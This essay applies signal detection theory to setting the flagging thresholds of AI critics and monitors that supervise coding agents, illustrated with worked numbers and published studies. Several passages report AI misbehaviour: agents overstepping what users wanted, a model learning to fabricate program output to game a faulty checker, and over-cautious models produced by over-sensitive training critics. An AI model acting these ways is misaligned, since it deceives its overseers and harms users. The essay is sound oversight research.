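# Choosing the Operating Point of an AI Critic That Supervises Other AI Systems

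## What an AI critic decides, and how signal detection theory describes it

An AI critic is a model that examines another AI system's work and reports whether something is wrong with it. Companies have started using critics because AI systems now produce work, especially computer code, faster than people can read it. A critic seldom has proof of an error, only evidence of varying strength, so somebody must decide how strong the evidence has to be before the critic flags the work. Lowering this threshold catches more errors but also flags more sound work. The critic's operating point is the resulting pair of rates, the rate at which it catches errors and the rate at which it wrongly flags sound work.

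Suppose a coding model rewrites the function that decides when a user's login has expired. A critic reads the change, perhaps runs a few tests, and returns a score of 1.4 on a scale where higher numbers mean stronger evidence of an error. The team that runs the critic has set the threshold for flagging at 1, so the critic flags the change, and an engineer looks at it before it reaches the product. If the team had set the threshold at 2, the critic would have given the change the same score but not flagged it.

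OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a working critic of roughly this kind. A small model scores everything a coding agent did on a task, and users can set the score at which they accept the result (here the scale is reversed, so high scores mean good work). Other critics have no visible numerical threshold. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) steer OpenAI's code reviewer with written guidelines that range from reporting only "the most critical and certain breaking issues" to sharing as many findings as possible. Changing the wording changes the reviewer's mix of catches and false alarms, so the guidelines also set a threshold.

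### Four outcomes and four rates

A change is either flawed or sound, and the critic either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A flag on a flawed change is a hit. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes one from the company's own work. A one-line change to a live service looked routine, but the AI reviewer flagged it as critical, and the change would have broken the service's authentication.

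Failing to flag a flawed change is a miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) also describes a miss. A change meant to clear a model's old reasoning once, after an idle hour, instead cleared it on every later turn, and users found the model forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated reviews. Flagging a sound change is a false alarm, and not flagging one is a correct rejection, which is the most common outcome when most work is sound.

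Four rates summarise these outcomes:

- The **hit rate** (H) is the share of flawed changes that the critic flags. Machine-learning researchers call it recall. The miss rate is 1 − H.
- The **false-alarm rate** (F) is the share of sound changes that the critic flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct.
- The **base rate** (p) is the share of all changes that are flawed before the critic looks at any of them.

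People often confuse precision with the hit rate, and the two can lie very far apart. An invented example, which runs through all the later sections, shows by how much. A critic reviews 10,000 code changes, of which 2% contain a serious error. That makes 200 flawed changes and 9,800 sound ones. At a middling threshold the critic produces these results:

| | Critic flags | Critic stays silent | Total |
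|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 168 hits | 32 misses | 200 |
| Sound changes | 1,555 false alarms | 8,245 correct rejections | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,723 | 8,277 | 10,000 |

The critic catches 84% of the errors and wrongly flags 16% of the sound changes, but only 168 of its 1,723 flags, roughly one in ten, mark real errors. This is because sound changes far outnumber errors, so even a small share of them produces more flags than the errors do. Precision, the share of flags that mark real errors, equals pH / (pH + (1 − p)F), where p is the base rate of errors, H is the share of errors caught, and F is the share of sound changes wrongly flagged. It therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the critic.

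Precision as low as the example's one correct flag in ten seems to occur in practice. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares AI code reviewers on a common benchmark. Two of the set-ups, both running Anthropic's Claude Code, had a precision of 7–8% and a recall of 23–29%. The paper's own system had a higher precision of 25–38%, but a recall of only 12–20%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the example's, because they count single comments matched against a list of known issues, while the example counts whole changes.

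### Two overlapping distributions of scores

The numbers in the example come from signal detection theory, which began with radar operators who had to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen was an aircraft or interference. *Acoustics Today* (2021) recounts that in the early 1950s Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall, of the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector, and Wilson Tanner applied it to psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Until then, psychophysicists had measured a listener's sensitivity by hits, with rough corrections for false alarms. This was a poor measure because a listener who always answers "yes" never misses a tone. David Green and John Swets set out the combined theory in a 1966 book, and *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) credits that book with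 spreading the theory through psychology and neighbouring fields.

Signal detection theory starts from the fact that evidence is noisy. Flawed changes tend to score higher than sound ones, but a sound change in an unusual style may look alarming, and a subtle error may go unnoticed. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a hypothetical test for glaucoma. Eye pressure below 10 always means a healthy eye and pressure above 40 always means disease, but readings in between occur in both. Any cutoff within that range therefore misclassifies some eyes. A cutoff of 20, for example, detects 90% of the diseased eyes but also wrongly diagnoses half of the healthy ones.

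In the standard model, the scores of sound changes and the scores of flawed changes each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the two curves have the same width. The units are arbitrary, so we can set the mean score of sound changes to 0 and measure scores in standard deviations. The mean score of flawed changes is then d' (read "d-prime"), the critic's sensitivity, which measures how far apart flawed and sound changes are on its score. The threshold t is a vertical line across both curves. The area to the right of the line is the hit rate under the flawed curve and the false-alarm rate under the sound curve.

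The critic in the running example has d' = 2. A threshold of 1 falls exactly midway between the two means, one standard deviation above the sound mean and one below the flawed mean. About 84% of a normal distribution lies above a point one standard deviation below its mean, and about 16% lies above a point one standard deviation above it, which is where the hit rate and false-alarm rate in the example came from. Moving the cut gives the critic's other operating points:

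| Threshold t | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | Errors caught (of 200) | Errors missed | False alarms (of 9,800) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 195 | 5 | 4,900 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 168 | 32 | 1,555 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 100 | 100 | 223 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 32 | 168 | 13 | 71% |

(The counts come from the unrounded rates.)

All four rows describe the same critic, with the same ability to tell good work from bad, at different thresholds. An engineer would think it flagged far too much at t = 0, but at t = 3 it flags so little that they would wonder whether it was running.

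A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of these operating points at once, plotting the hit rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis). The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the critic flags nothing and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, the example's curve rises almost vertically through a hit rate of 0.16 to one of 0.50, while the false-alarm rate stays close to zero. It bends near the point for t = 1, where the hit rate is 0.84 and the false-alarm rate is 0.16. It then runs nearly flat, passing through a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, to the top right corner, where the critic flags everything. A critic that guessed at random would trace the straight diagonal between the two corners. A better critic's curve bows further from that diagonal, towards the top left.

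The bend means that each further cut in the threshold adds more false alarms per extra error caught. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches 68 more errors and adds about 210 false alarms, or about three per extra error. Going from 2 to 1 catches another 68 errors, with about 20 more false alarms for each. Going from 1 to 0 catches only 27 more, with well over a hundred more false alarms for each. The best threshold depends on how bad a miss and a false alarm each are and on how common errors are. A later section derives the rule for choosing it.

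A common summary of an ROC curve is the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the example's critic, with a d' of 2, is a good one at 0.92. OpenHands reports 0.69 on real outcomes for the best critic version it trained, where success meant that the agent's code survived in the project. If the equal-width model holds for that critic, 0.69 corresponds to a d' of about 0.7. At the same 1,555 false alarms, such a critic would catch about 76 of the example's 200 errors, compared with 168 for the better critic, and changing its threshold could not make up the difference.

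### Telling poor sight from suspicion

In practice nobody sees the two curves. An evaluator has a set of items whose true state is known, counts the critic's hits and false alarms, and works backwards. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, who study when language models decide to act, give the two standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. At t = 1, the example gives d' = 1 − (−1) = 2, as expected, and c = 0.

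The criterion, c, is how much evidence the critic needs before it flags, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. A negative c means the critic leans towards flagging, and a positive c means it leans against it. In the example c is t − 1, so the four thresholds in the table correspond to criteria of −1, 0, 1 and 2, while d' stays at 2. Landy's handbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, instead uses c for the distance from the sound mean, which is t here. The term "sensitivity" is even more confusing, because doctors and many machine-learning researchers use it for the hit rate rather than d'.

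*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on 90 code patches written by AI agents. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a recheck found 55 of them wrong. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, at its high effort setting, rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones. That is a hit rate of 0.55 and a false-alarm rate of 0.06, which give a d' of about 1.7 and a c of about 0.7. The reviewer tells correct patches from wrong ones moderately well and is biased toward accepting patches. The estimate of d' is rough, because one more false alarm among the 35 correct patches would lower it to 1.5 and one fewer would raise it to 2.0.

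Two numbers describe a critic better than accuracy alone. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when errors are rare. In the running example, the critic at t = 1 is right 84% of the time, while a "critic" that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, avoids this problem by giving flawed and sound items equal weight, however many there are of each. But it doesn't show whether a low score comes from a poorly placed threshold or from difficulty telling flawed items from sound ones. At t = 0, the example's critic has a balanced accuracy of 0.74. A much weaker critic, with a d' of 1.28 and its threshold exactly at the midpoint, also scores 0.74. The stronger critic only needs a higher threshold. Changing the threshold will not help the weaker one, which needs better training, more context or a better underlying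 model.

Dong and colleagues found such a pair among real models. On a test of deciding when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. The gemma model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the Phi model called it most of the time, often when it should not have. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, apply the point to AI overseers. They argue that a judge that rejects more work may be no better at spotting errors and may only have a lower threshold for rejection.

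Something close to this happened when Shen and colleagues raised the effort setting of their smallest model, Haiku 5.5, from low to medium. It caught 20 wrong patches instead of 12, which would look like progress if only catches were counted, but its false alarms rose from 2 to 7 and its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.58. In signal detection terms, its criterion fell from about 1.2 to 0.6, and d' did not improve. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the counts are small and three malformed reviews at medium effort were recorded as rejections. At high effort, the model made 27 catches and 4 false alarms, and its balanced accuracy was 0.69, which suggests that it was better at telling wrong patches from correct ones.

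The written reviews support the same conclusion. Across all three models and all effort settings, the reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times, and in 111 of those cases the review described the defect that made the patch wrong. Other misses look more like failures to detect the defect. When Anthropic later reran its automated review on the changes that had made the model forgetful, with the surrounding code repositories added for context, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This single case cannot separate sensitivity from criterion, since the newer model might also flag more readily. Separating them requires measuring how often each model flags items, across many flawed and many sound ones.

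### Where the model simplifies

The standard model assumes, for convenience, that the two curves are equally wide. Flawed changes range from those with glaring errors to those with nearly invisible ones, so their scores may well spread more widely than those of sound changes. If the flawed curve in the example were 1.5 times as wide, the critic would catch about 50 errors instead of 32 at t = 3, and about 182 instead of 195 at t = 0. Strict thresholds would then perform better than the table suggests, and lenient ones worse. Landy describes how to check for unequal widths by plotting the ROC curve as z-scores instead of proportions. On this plot, the standard model's curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, and unequal widths change the slope. The check needs several operating points, however, and a critic that outputs only pass or fail provides just one.

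The model also gives every item a single score. A real reviewer may leave several comments on one change, each with its own strength of evidence. These have to be reduced to one score, for instance by using only the most serious comment, and that score doesn't show whether the critic was right for the right reason. Shen and colleagues examined 205 rejections of wrong patches, all of which count as hits. In 146 of them, the comments identified the defect that the stricter tests had exposed. In 23 they identified it partly, and in 36 they identified something else.

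Moving the threshold on a single stored score cannot change d', because the scores stay the same. Adjusting a critic by other means can change it. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is, shifts only the criterion. Over 168,000 trials with three models, changing the temperature shifted both sensitivity and criterion. New instructions to a critic may do the same, so it is safer to measure both again than to assume that only the criterion has moved.

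The hardest assumption to satisfy is that every item is either flawed or sound. Parasuraman and colleagues use air traffic control as an example. In the airspace they consider, two aircraft are legally in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller may treat a horizontal gap of 8 miles as urgent in crowded airspace, but may be unconcerned by a gap of 6 in calm conditions. They therefore let an item count as a signal to some degree between 0 and 1, and compute hits and false alarms from those degrees.

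Code has the same problem. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), the study behind the OpenHands critic, judges an agent's work partly by the fraction of its code that survives. One version of the training counted work as good only if all of the code survived, and another if at least half did. If three quarters of the code survives, a flag on the work is a hit under the first rule and a false alarm under the second. Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 patches against written rules and changed 11 of the verdicts, 8 from wrong to correct and 3 from correct to wrong. Even then, a model they used to label the patches judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong ones, the original request did not require what the failing test checked. If that judgment is right, some of the reviewer's misses were sound decisions, and its true hit rate is higher than 0.55. A team that wants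 to use these formulas first has to write down what counts as a serious error.

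## Deciding what a flag does and what each mistake costs

Once a team has defined a serious error, it needs to estimate two costs, each relative to the correct verdict. The cost of a miss (M) is the loss from not flagging a flawed item, and the cost of a false alarm (A) is the loss from flagging a sound one. Both depend on what happens after a flag. For example, a false alarm may waste fifteen minutes if the flag only adds a comment, but it may halt an overnight job if the flag blocks the work.

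| A flag triggers | A false alarm consumes | A miss consumes |
|---|---|---|
| A comment on a code change | The author's time to check it, and sometimes a needless edit that adds a bug | Repair time later, plus any damage the error does first |
| A block on an agent's action | Delay, a detour, or an interruption for the user | Whatever the action deletes or leaks, perhaps for good |
| An automatic retry | Computing time and a short delay | Whatever the flawed first attempt costs downstream |
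| A call to a person | An expert's attention, which other flags then lack | The chance for anyone to step in |
| A lower reward in training | Some of the learning that a good answer should have produced | Training effort, which goes into teaching the model a bad answer |

Google applied this reasoning to its older, rule-based code checkers. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a check that stopped code from compiling had to produce no "effective false positives", meaning warnings that developers took no positive action on. For a check that only left a comment during code review, up to 10% of warnings could be effective false positives.

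Wrongly blocking an action does little harm when the agent can recover by itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI critic that approves or denies what a coding agent wants to do outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it may act freely. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the critic reviewed 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

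A team can also attach a milder consequence to weaker evidence. The AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested often named a concern about a wrong patch and accepted the patch anyway. A note to the author can reasonably have a lower threshold than a rejection, because a note takes a minute to read while a rejection sends the work back for another round.

### OpenAI's case for precision

The most explicit public reasoning about these costs concerns the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By December 2025 it reviewed every code change proposed inside the company, and it had been handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day since at least October. Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail because people find them impractical and bypass them. They therefore put precision before recall, accepting "modestly reduced recall" in return for fewer false alarms and more trust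 from developers. They want the reviewer's comments to maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

The first term is the chance that the comment is right, multiplied by what a correct comment saves. The formula then subtracts the full effort of verifying the comment, because somebody has to check it whether it is right or wrong. The last term covers the further damage that a wrong comment does. A correct comment can still have negative value, and their example is one that points out a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

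Instructions move the reviewer along the trade-off between precision and recall. OpenAI lets each project put its own instructions in a file in its repository because codebases differ in risk and need different levels of scrutiny, as Trębacz said in a talk on the reviewer. Better information improves both precision and recall. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, which no change of threshold could have achieved. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

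In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two sets of changes differ. The gap might mean that the comments on AI-written code are weaker, or that people are less willing to revise code they did not write. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4% of reviews from CodeRabbit, another AI reviewer, rejected 56.3%, and started a discussion in response to the remaining 7.3%.

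The 46% may differ from precision, because a code change does not prove that the comment was right or that the author fixed the problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a developer described seeing people follow plausible but nonsensical AI comments and introduce problems. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) used artificial revision histories to test a rule that counts a concern as resolved once the commented line has changed. In 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still there, the rule counted it as resolved. This shows how the measure can fail, but not how often real authors leave problems in place. Authors also ignore some correct comments, which makes the measure understate precision in those cases.

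### The break-even probability of a comment

OpenAI's formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making. Let P be the probability that the comment is right, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of verifying it, and D the further damage from a false alarm. The comment has positive value when

P × S − V − (1 − P) × D > 0

Collecting the terms in P gives P × (S + D) > V + D, and therefore

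P > (V + D) / (S + D)

Suppose that verifying a comment takes 0.25 hours and a false alarm does another 0.25 hours of damage. If a correct comment saves 10 hours, the break-even probability is 0.5 / 10.25, or 4.9%. If it saves only 1 hour, the break-even probability is 0.5 / 1.25, or 40%. A critic whose suspicion has a 20% chance of being right should therefore comment in the first case but not in the second.

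In terms of the two costs defined earlier, a false alarm costs A = V + D, because someone checks the comment for nothing and then suffers the damage. A miss costs M = S − V, because catching the error would have saved S but taken V to check. The break-even probability is A / (A + M), which depends only on the ratio of M to A. If S is 10 hours, M is 9.75 hours and A is 0.5 hours, so the ratio is 19.5.

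Subtracting the cost of the correct verdict from the cost of each mistake can change the ratio between the two mistakes' costs a good deal. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives medical and social costs for a lead-poisoning test. A missed case cost $6,159 and a false alarm $168, a ratio of about 37. But a correctly detected case still cost $4,361, and a healthy child with a negative test cost $63. The mistakes themselves therefore added $1,798 and $105, a ratio of about 17. Similarly, finding an error in an old software module saves little if nobody intends to repair it, however much harm the error does.

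The break-even probability applies to each comment separately, not to the critic's average. A critic whose comments are right half the time may still make some with a 2% chance of being right. It may also withhold many with a 20% chance, which would be a loss if each catch saves 10 hours.

### Estimating the costs

A team can start by using its own incident records to estimate the harm from a miss. If an error takes 40 hours to deal with once it reaches users, but later tests stop three out of four such errors with little effort, catching one early saves about 10 hours on average. Replaying old changes through the critic shows which incidents it might have prevented. OpenAI reports such a trial at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Engineers judged that Codex's feedback would have made a difference in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the incidents examined. This kind of replay covers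 only changes known to have gone wrong, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

Teams can easily overestimate what a correct flag saves. During a company-wide week of bug fixing in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%, and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* concludes that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Teams can also easily underestimate how long it takes to check a flag. Trębacz recalled several occasions when she first thought a comment on her code was wrong, then spent an hour digging before she found it was right. If verification takes 1 hour instead of 0.25, the break-even probability for a 10-hour saving rises from 4.9% to 12%.

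When there is no record of a cost, someone has to ask people for a judgement, usually with the question "how many false alarms would you accept to avoid one miss?" If the answer is N, then M is N times A, and the break-even probability is 1 / (N + 1). If the team in the running example would accept 50 false alarms to avoid missing one serious error, its critic should flag any change with more than about a 2% chance of containing one.

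Small differences in wording can change the threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. One of the 10 finds the cancer, so the doctor accepts 9 needless biopsies per cancer found, and the break-even probability is 10%. The paper also describes a way to find the threshold without asking for a ratio. Almost everyone would agree to act on a 99% risk and ignore a 1% risk, so the questioner moves inwards from both ends until the person is unsure. The answer can then be converted to a ratio as a check. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* gives the example of a panel that would treat heart-attack patients more aggressively above a 2% risk of death, which implies that the panel considers a correct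 decision to treat to be worth 49 times the harm of a needless one.

People differ widely in how many false alarms they would accept to find one more real case. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered 75 patients and 50 health professionals a choice between two bowel scans, one of which found more cancers but raised more false alarms. The researchers varied the number of extra false alarms to find the point at which each person switched to the other scan. The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false alarms per additional cancer found, the highest number on offer, while the median professional accepted 1,250. A quarter of the participants would not switch at any number offered. About a third of those who at first refused to trade did so after seeing slides that stressed the harms of a false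 alarm, so a person's first answer may not be settled.

The same experiment shows how much depends on framing. Participants accepted 2,250 false alarms per extra cancer detected, but only 6 per extra polyp (a growth that can become cancerous). Yet the rise in the false-alarm rate they tolerated differed only threefold, at 45 percentage points for cancer and 15 for polyps. The rest of the gap arose because polyps were 125 times as common. Participants saw both the percentages and the counts, and they may have been reacting more to the percentages. A team asking about code changes should therefore ask the question in both forms and look into any disagreement between the answers.

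Studies of other cancers disagree just as widely. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* found that people would accept 205 false positives for one life saved. It cites a breast-cancer study with an estimate of about 48, and another in which 63% of women thought 500 or more reasonable. Since a single elicited number deserves little confidence, it is better to use a range. If a team thinks a catch saves between 5 and 20 hours, the break-even probability lies between 2.5% and 9.5%, with the other costs as before. Wherever the true value lies in that range, the critic should comment on a suspicion with a 15% chance of being right but not on one with a 1% chance. The team only needs to refine its estimate if many suspicions have probabilities between 2.5% and 9.5%.

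The costs that teams forget usually arise after the check itself. A false alarm can make developers trust the next flag less, or switch the critic off and lose its correct flags too. Trębacz and colleagues describe this happening with human approval prompts. Frustrated users gave their agents full access, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Teams that count only engineers' time also leave out the most commonly forgotten cost of a miss, which is harm to people outside the company, such as customers whose data a flaw exposes.

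### Where putting precision first fails

OpenAI's formula alone does not justify a preference for high precision. With a saving of 10 hours and 0.25 hours of verification, the break-even probability reaches 50% only if each false alarm does a further 9.5 hours of damage. Wasted time cannot account for that much damage, but lost trust might. Suppose a critic will save a team 950 hours over the next year, and each false alarm raises the chance that the team immediately abandons it by one percentage point. Each false alarm then reduces expected savings by 9.5 hours. The argument for precision therefore depends on how much false alarms increase the chance that users abandon the critic, which none of these studies measured.

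Google's experience supports the case for precision. It stopped showing FindBugs warnings in code review in 2011, partly because useless warnings had made developers lose confidence in the tool. Newman and colleagues' survey of 2,590 developers at Microsoft fits the case less well. The most frequent problem was missed issues: 54% of respondents said AI review failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, compared with 42% for nitpicking comments and 35% for inaccurate ones. Only 4% said they mostly ignored AI comments, and 11% had scaled back AI review after complaints or seen others do so. These answers suggest that many developers will tolerate some noise, but they do not refute the case for precision, because even a good reviewer misses something and the question measured how often problems occurred, not how much they mattered.

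The case for precision is strongest when a flag is a comment that people are free to ignore and later checks will stop most of the errors it misses. It weakens as misses do more harm. If catching an error saves 500 hours, the break-even probability is 0.1%, and only a very large loss of trust could justify a threshold near 50%. A team should tolerate many needless blocks to prevent an action that would delete a customer's only backup. The main reason for precision, keeping people's trust, also doesn't apply when no person sees the flag, as with an automatic retry.

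A miss does more harm as engineers come to rely on the critic. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In the Microsoft survey, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. While engineers still read every change, they may catch what the critic misses. Once they stop, its misses go straight to users, and a flagging threshold chosen when engineers read everything is too high.

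User feedback may not reveal a critic's misses. An author sees every false alarm on the day it appears, but learns of a miss only if the error later surfaces and someone traces it back. More than 80% of the reactions to the OpenAI reviewer's comments were positive, which is good evidence that people like the comments they receive, but these reactions don't measure how many errors the reviewer missed. A team that tunes its critic on reactions alone will tend to make it flag too few errors.

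### Critics used in training

A critic can score a model's answers during training, where a flag lowers the reward. Trębacz and colleagues argue that such a critic should flag more readily than a deployed one. The training critic can be over-sensitive without annoying anyone, and it can use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed critic often has to guess what the developer intended. They advise against using one critic for both jobs. A coding model trained against an over-sensitive critic may also become overly cautious or stylised in ways that frustrate users.

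Experiments support the direction of this advice. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic, using an otherwise perfect checker with deliberate faults. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the model learned to avoid the mark and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker, though it took longer. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy levelled off lower than with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation program output with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. These outcomes depended on whether the model could learn to trigger the error and how much doing so interfered with solving the problem. The checker's error rate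 at the start of training did not predict them.

False alarms still do harm in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that wrongly rejecting correct answers slows early learning and can lower final accuracy. In one study, correcting these rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Their review suggests that when errors are random, the speed of learning depends on the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and that misses do somewhat more harm than false alarms when this difference is the same. In a coding experiment where the difference was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms, 14.6 when most were misses, and 20.8 when there were no errors. A training critic should therefore lean towards flagging, but not too far, because the difference falls to zero and the model learns nothing if the critic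 rejects everything.

### Whose costs count

Since the 1950s, philosophers have debated a general form of this problem called inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Kaivanto and Steel trace the classic version to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge how much uncertainty is tolerable, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Heather Douglas later argued that scientists have a moral responsibility to weigh such consequences.

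Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. An AI critic could likewise attach a probability of error to every change, which would let a payments team and a team writing a prototype act differently on the same score. But this does not remove the value judgement. Nobody will read 10,000 scores with equal care, so somebody still has to decide where to stop reading, and a system that blocks actions automatically needs a cutoff before it can run.

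The choice is contentious because the two kinds of mistake often harm different people. Developers lose time to false alarms, while many of the misses harm users or people who have never heard of the product. A threshold that developers set for their own convenience will probably be too high for everyone else. The medical examples show how much it can matter who chooses. In the bowel-scan experiment, patients accepted more than three times as many false alarms per cancer as professionals did. In a 1971 tuberculosis study that Kaivanto and Steel discuss, physicians judged how bad each mistake was, and they took into account their own self-esteem and their reputation with colleagues.

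Kaivanto and Steel's remedy is to work backwards from a threshold to the costs that would justify it, and then ask whose costs they are. With Google's 10% limit, for example, if a check was barely worth keeping when one warning in ten was useless, then one useless warning did as much harm as nine useful ones did good. That may be reasonable for minor style problems, or if the figure includes lost trust, but it would be very hard to defend for flaws that expose customers' data. The calculation shows only which values would justify the limit, and Google may have chosen it for other reasons, such as simplicity.

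A default setting also reflects a choice of this kind. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance of precision and recall an "opinionated guess" and let projects override it. In practice, this gives the decision to whoever can edit the instruction file, usually the developers who have to deal with the false alarms. Their estimate of A should count because they know best how much harm a false alarm does, and because the critic protects nobody if they refuse to use it. The estimate of M should come from people accountable for the harm from misses, such as those responsible for security or customer support, and where possible from the customers themselves. Someone accountable for both kinds of loss should then set the ratio and write down the reasons, so that people harmed by misses can challenge it.

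## Estimating how often the supervised system errs

The probability that a change is flawed depends on the base rate as well as the critic's evidence, so the base rate also affects whether that probability exceeds the break-even probability. The table uses the formula for precision, pH / (pH + (1 − p)F), to show the size of this effect for the running example's critic at t = 1, where H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, for 10,000 changes at three base rates.

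| Base rate p | Flawed changes | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,683 | 1,269 | 57% |
| 2% | 200 | 168 | 1,555 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 17 | 1,583 | 1% |

The critic tells good work from bad equally well in all three rows. The odds that a flagged change is flawed equal p / (1 − p) multiplied by H / F. H / F is the likelihood ratio of a flag. Here it is about 5.3, meaning that flawed changes are 5.3 times as likely as sound ones to be flagged. At a base rate of 2%, the odds start at 1 to 49, and a flag raises them to about 1 to 9. Making errors ten times rarer lowers these odds about as much as making the false-alarm rate ten times higher.

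When errors are very rare, even an excellent critic produces mostly false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often users of Pinterest, an image-sharing site, see content that breaks its rules. If one view in 1,000 shows such content, a labelling model with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about as many false detections as true ones.

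### Why a test set cannot supply the base rate

People who build a test set need enough errors to measure the hit rate, so they include a far higher share of errors than ordinary work contains. In Shen and colleagues' test of Claude reviewers, 61% of the patches were wrong, and the strongest reviewer had a precision of 94%. If only 2% of the patches were wrong, its precision would be 16% at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

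Real errors can be hard to collect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by a coding agent. The company tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, but had only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping what the user wanted. Each case required the agent to attempt something dangerous and a person to notice and label it. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones.

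The company gathered the two sets in different ways, so dividing 52 by 10,000 would not give a base rate. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. It would be 68% if one action in 100 were dangerous, 17% if one in 1,000 were, and 2% if one in 10,000 were. Planted errors can also distort the hit rate. Anthropic warns in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) against taking a 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks as the miss rate on real traffic.

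Serious errors in real use tend to be rare. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions with its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation set off the most serious kind. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, though this excludes anything the monitor missed.

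Errors also cluster in a few types. *ADR* (2026) describes a security monitor for companies' AI agents and includes a benchmark that covers a broad range of attacks. But in production, leaks of passwords and other data were relatively common, while other attacks were very rare. Analysts judged 49% of the production alerts to be false. These false alerts often came from long, harmless sessions that had looked suspicious.

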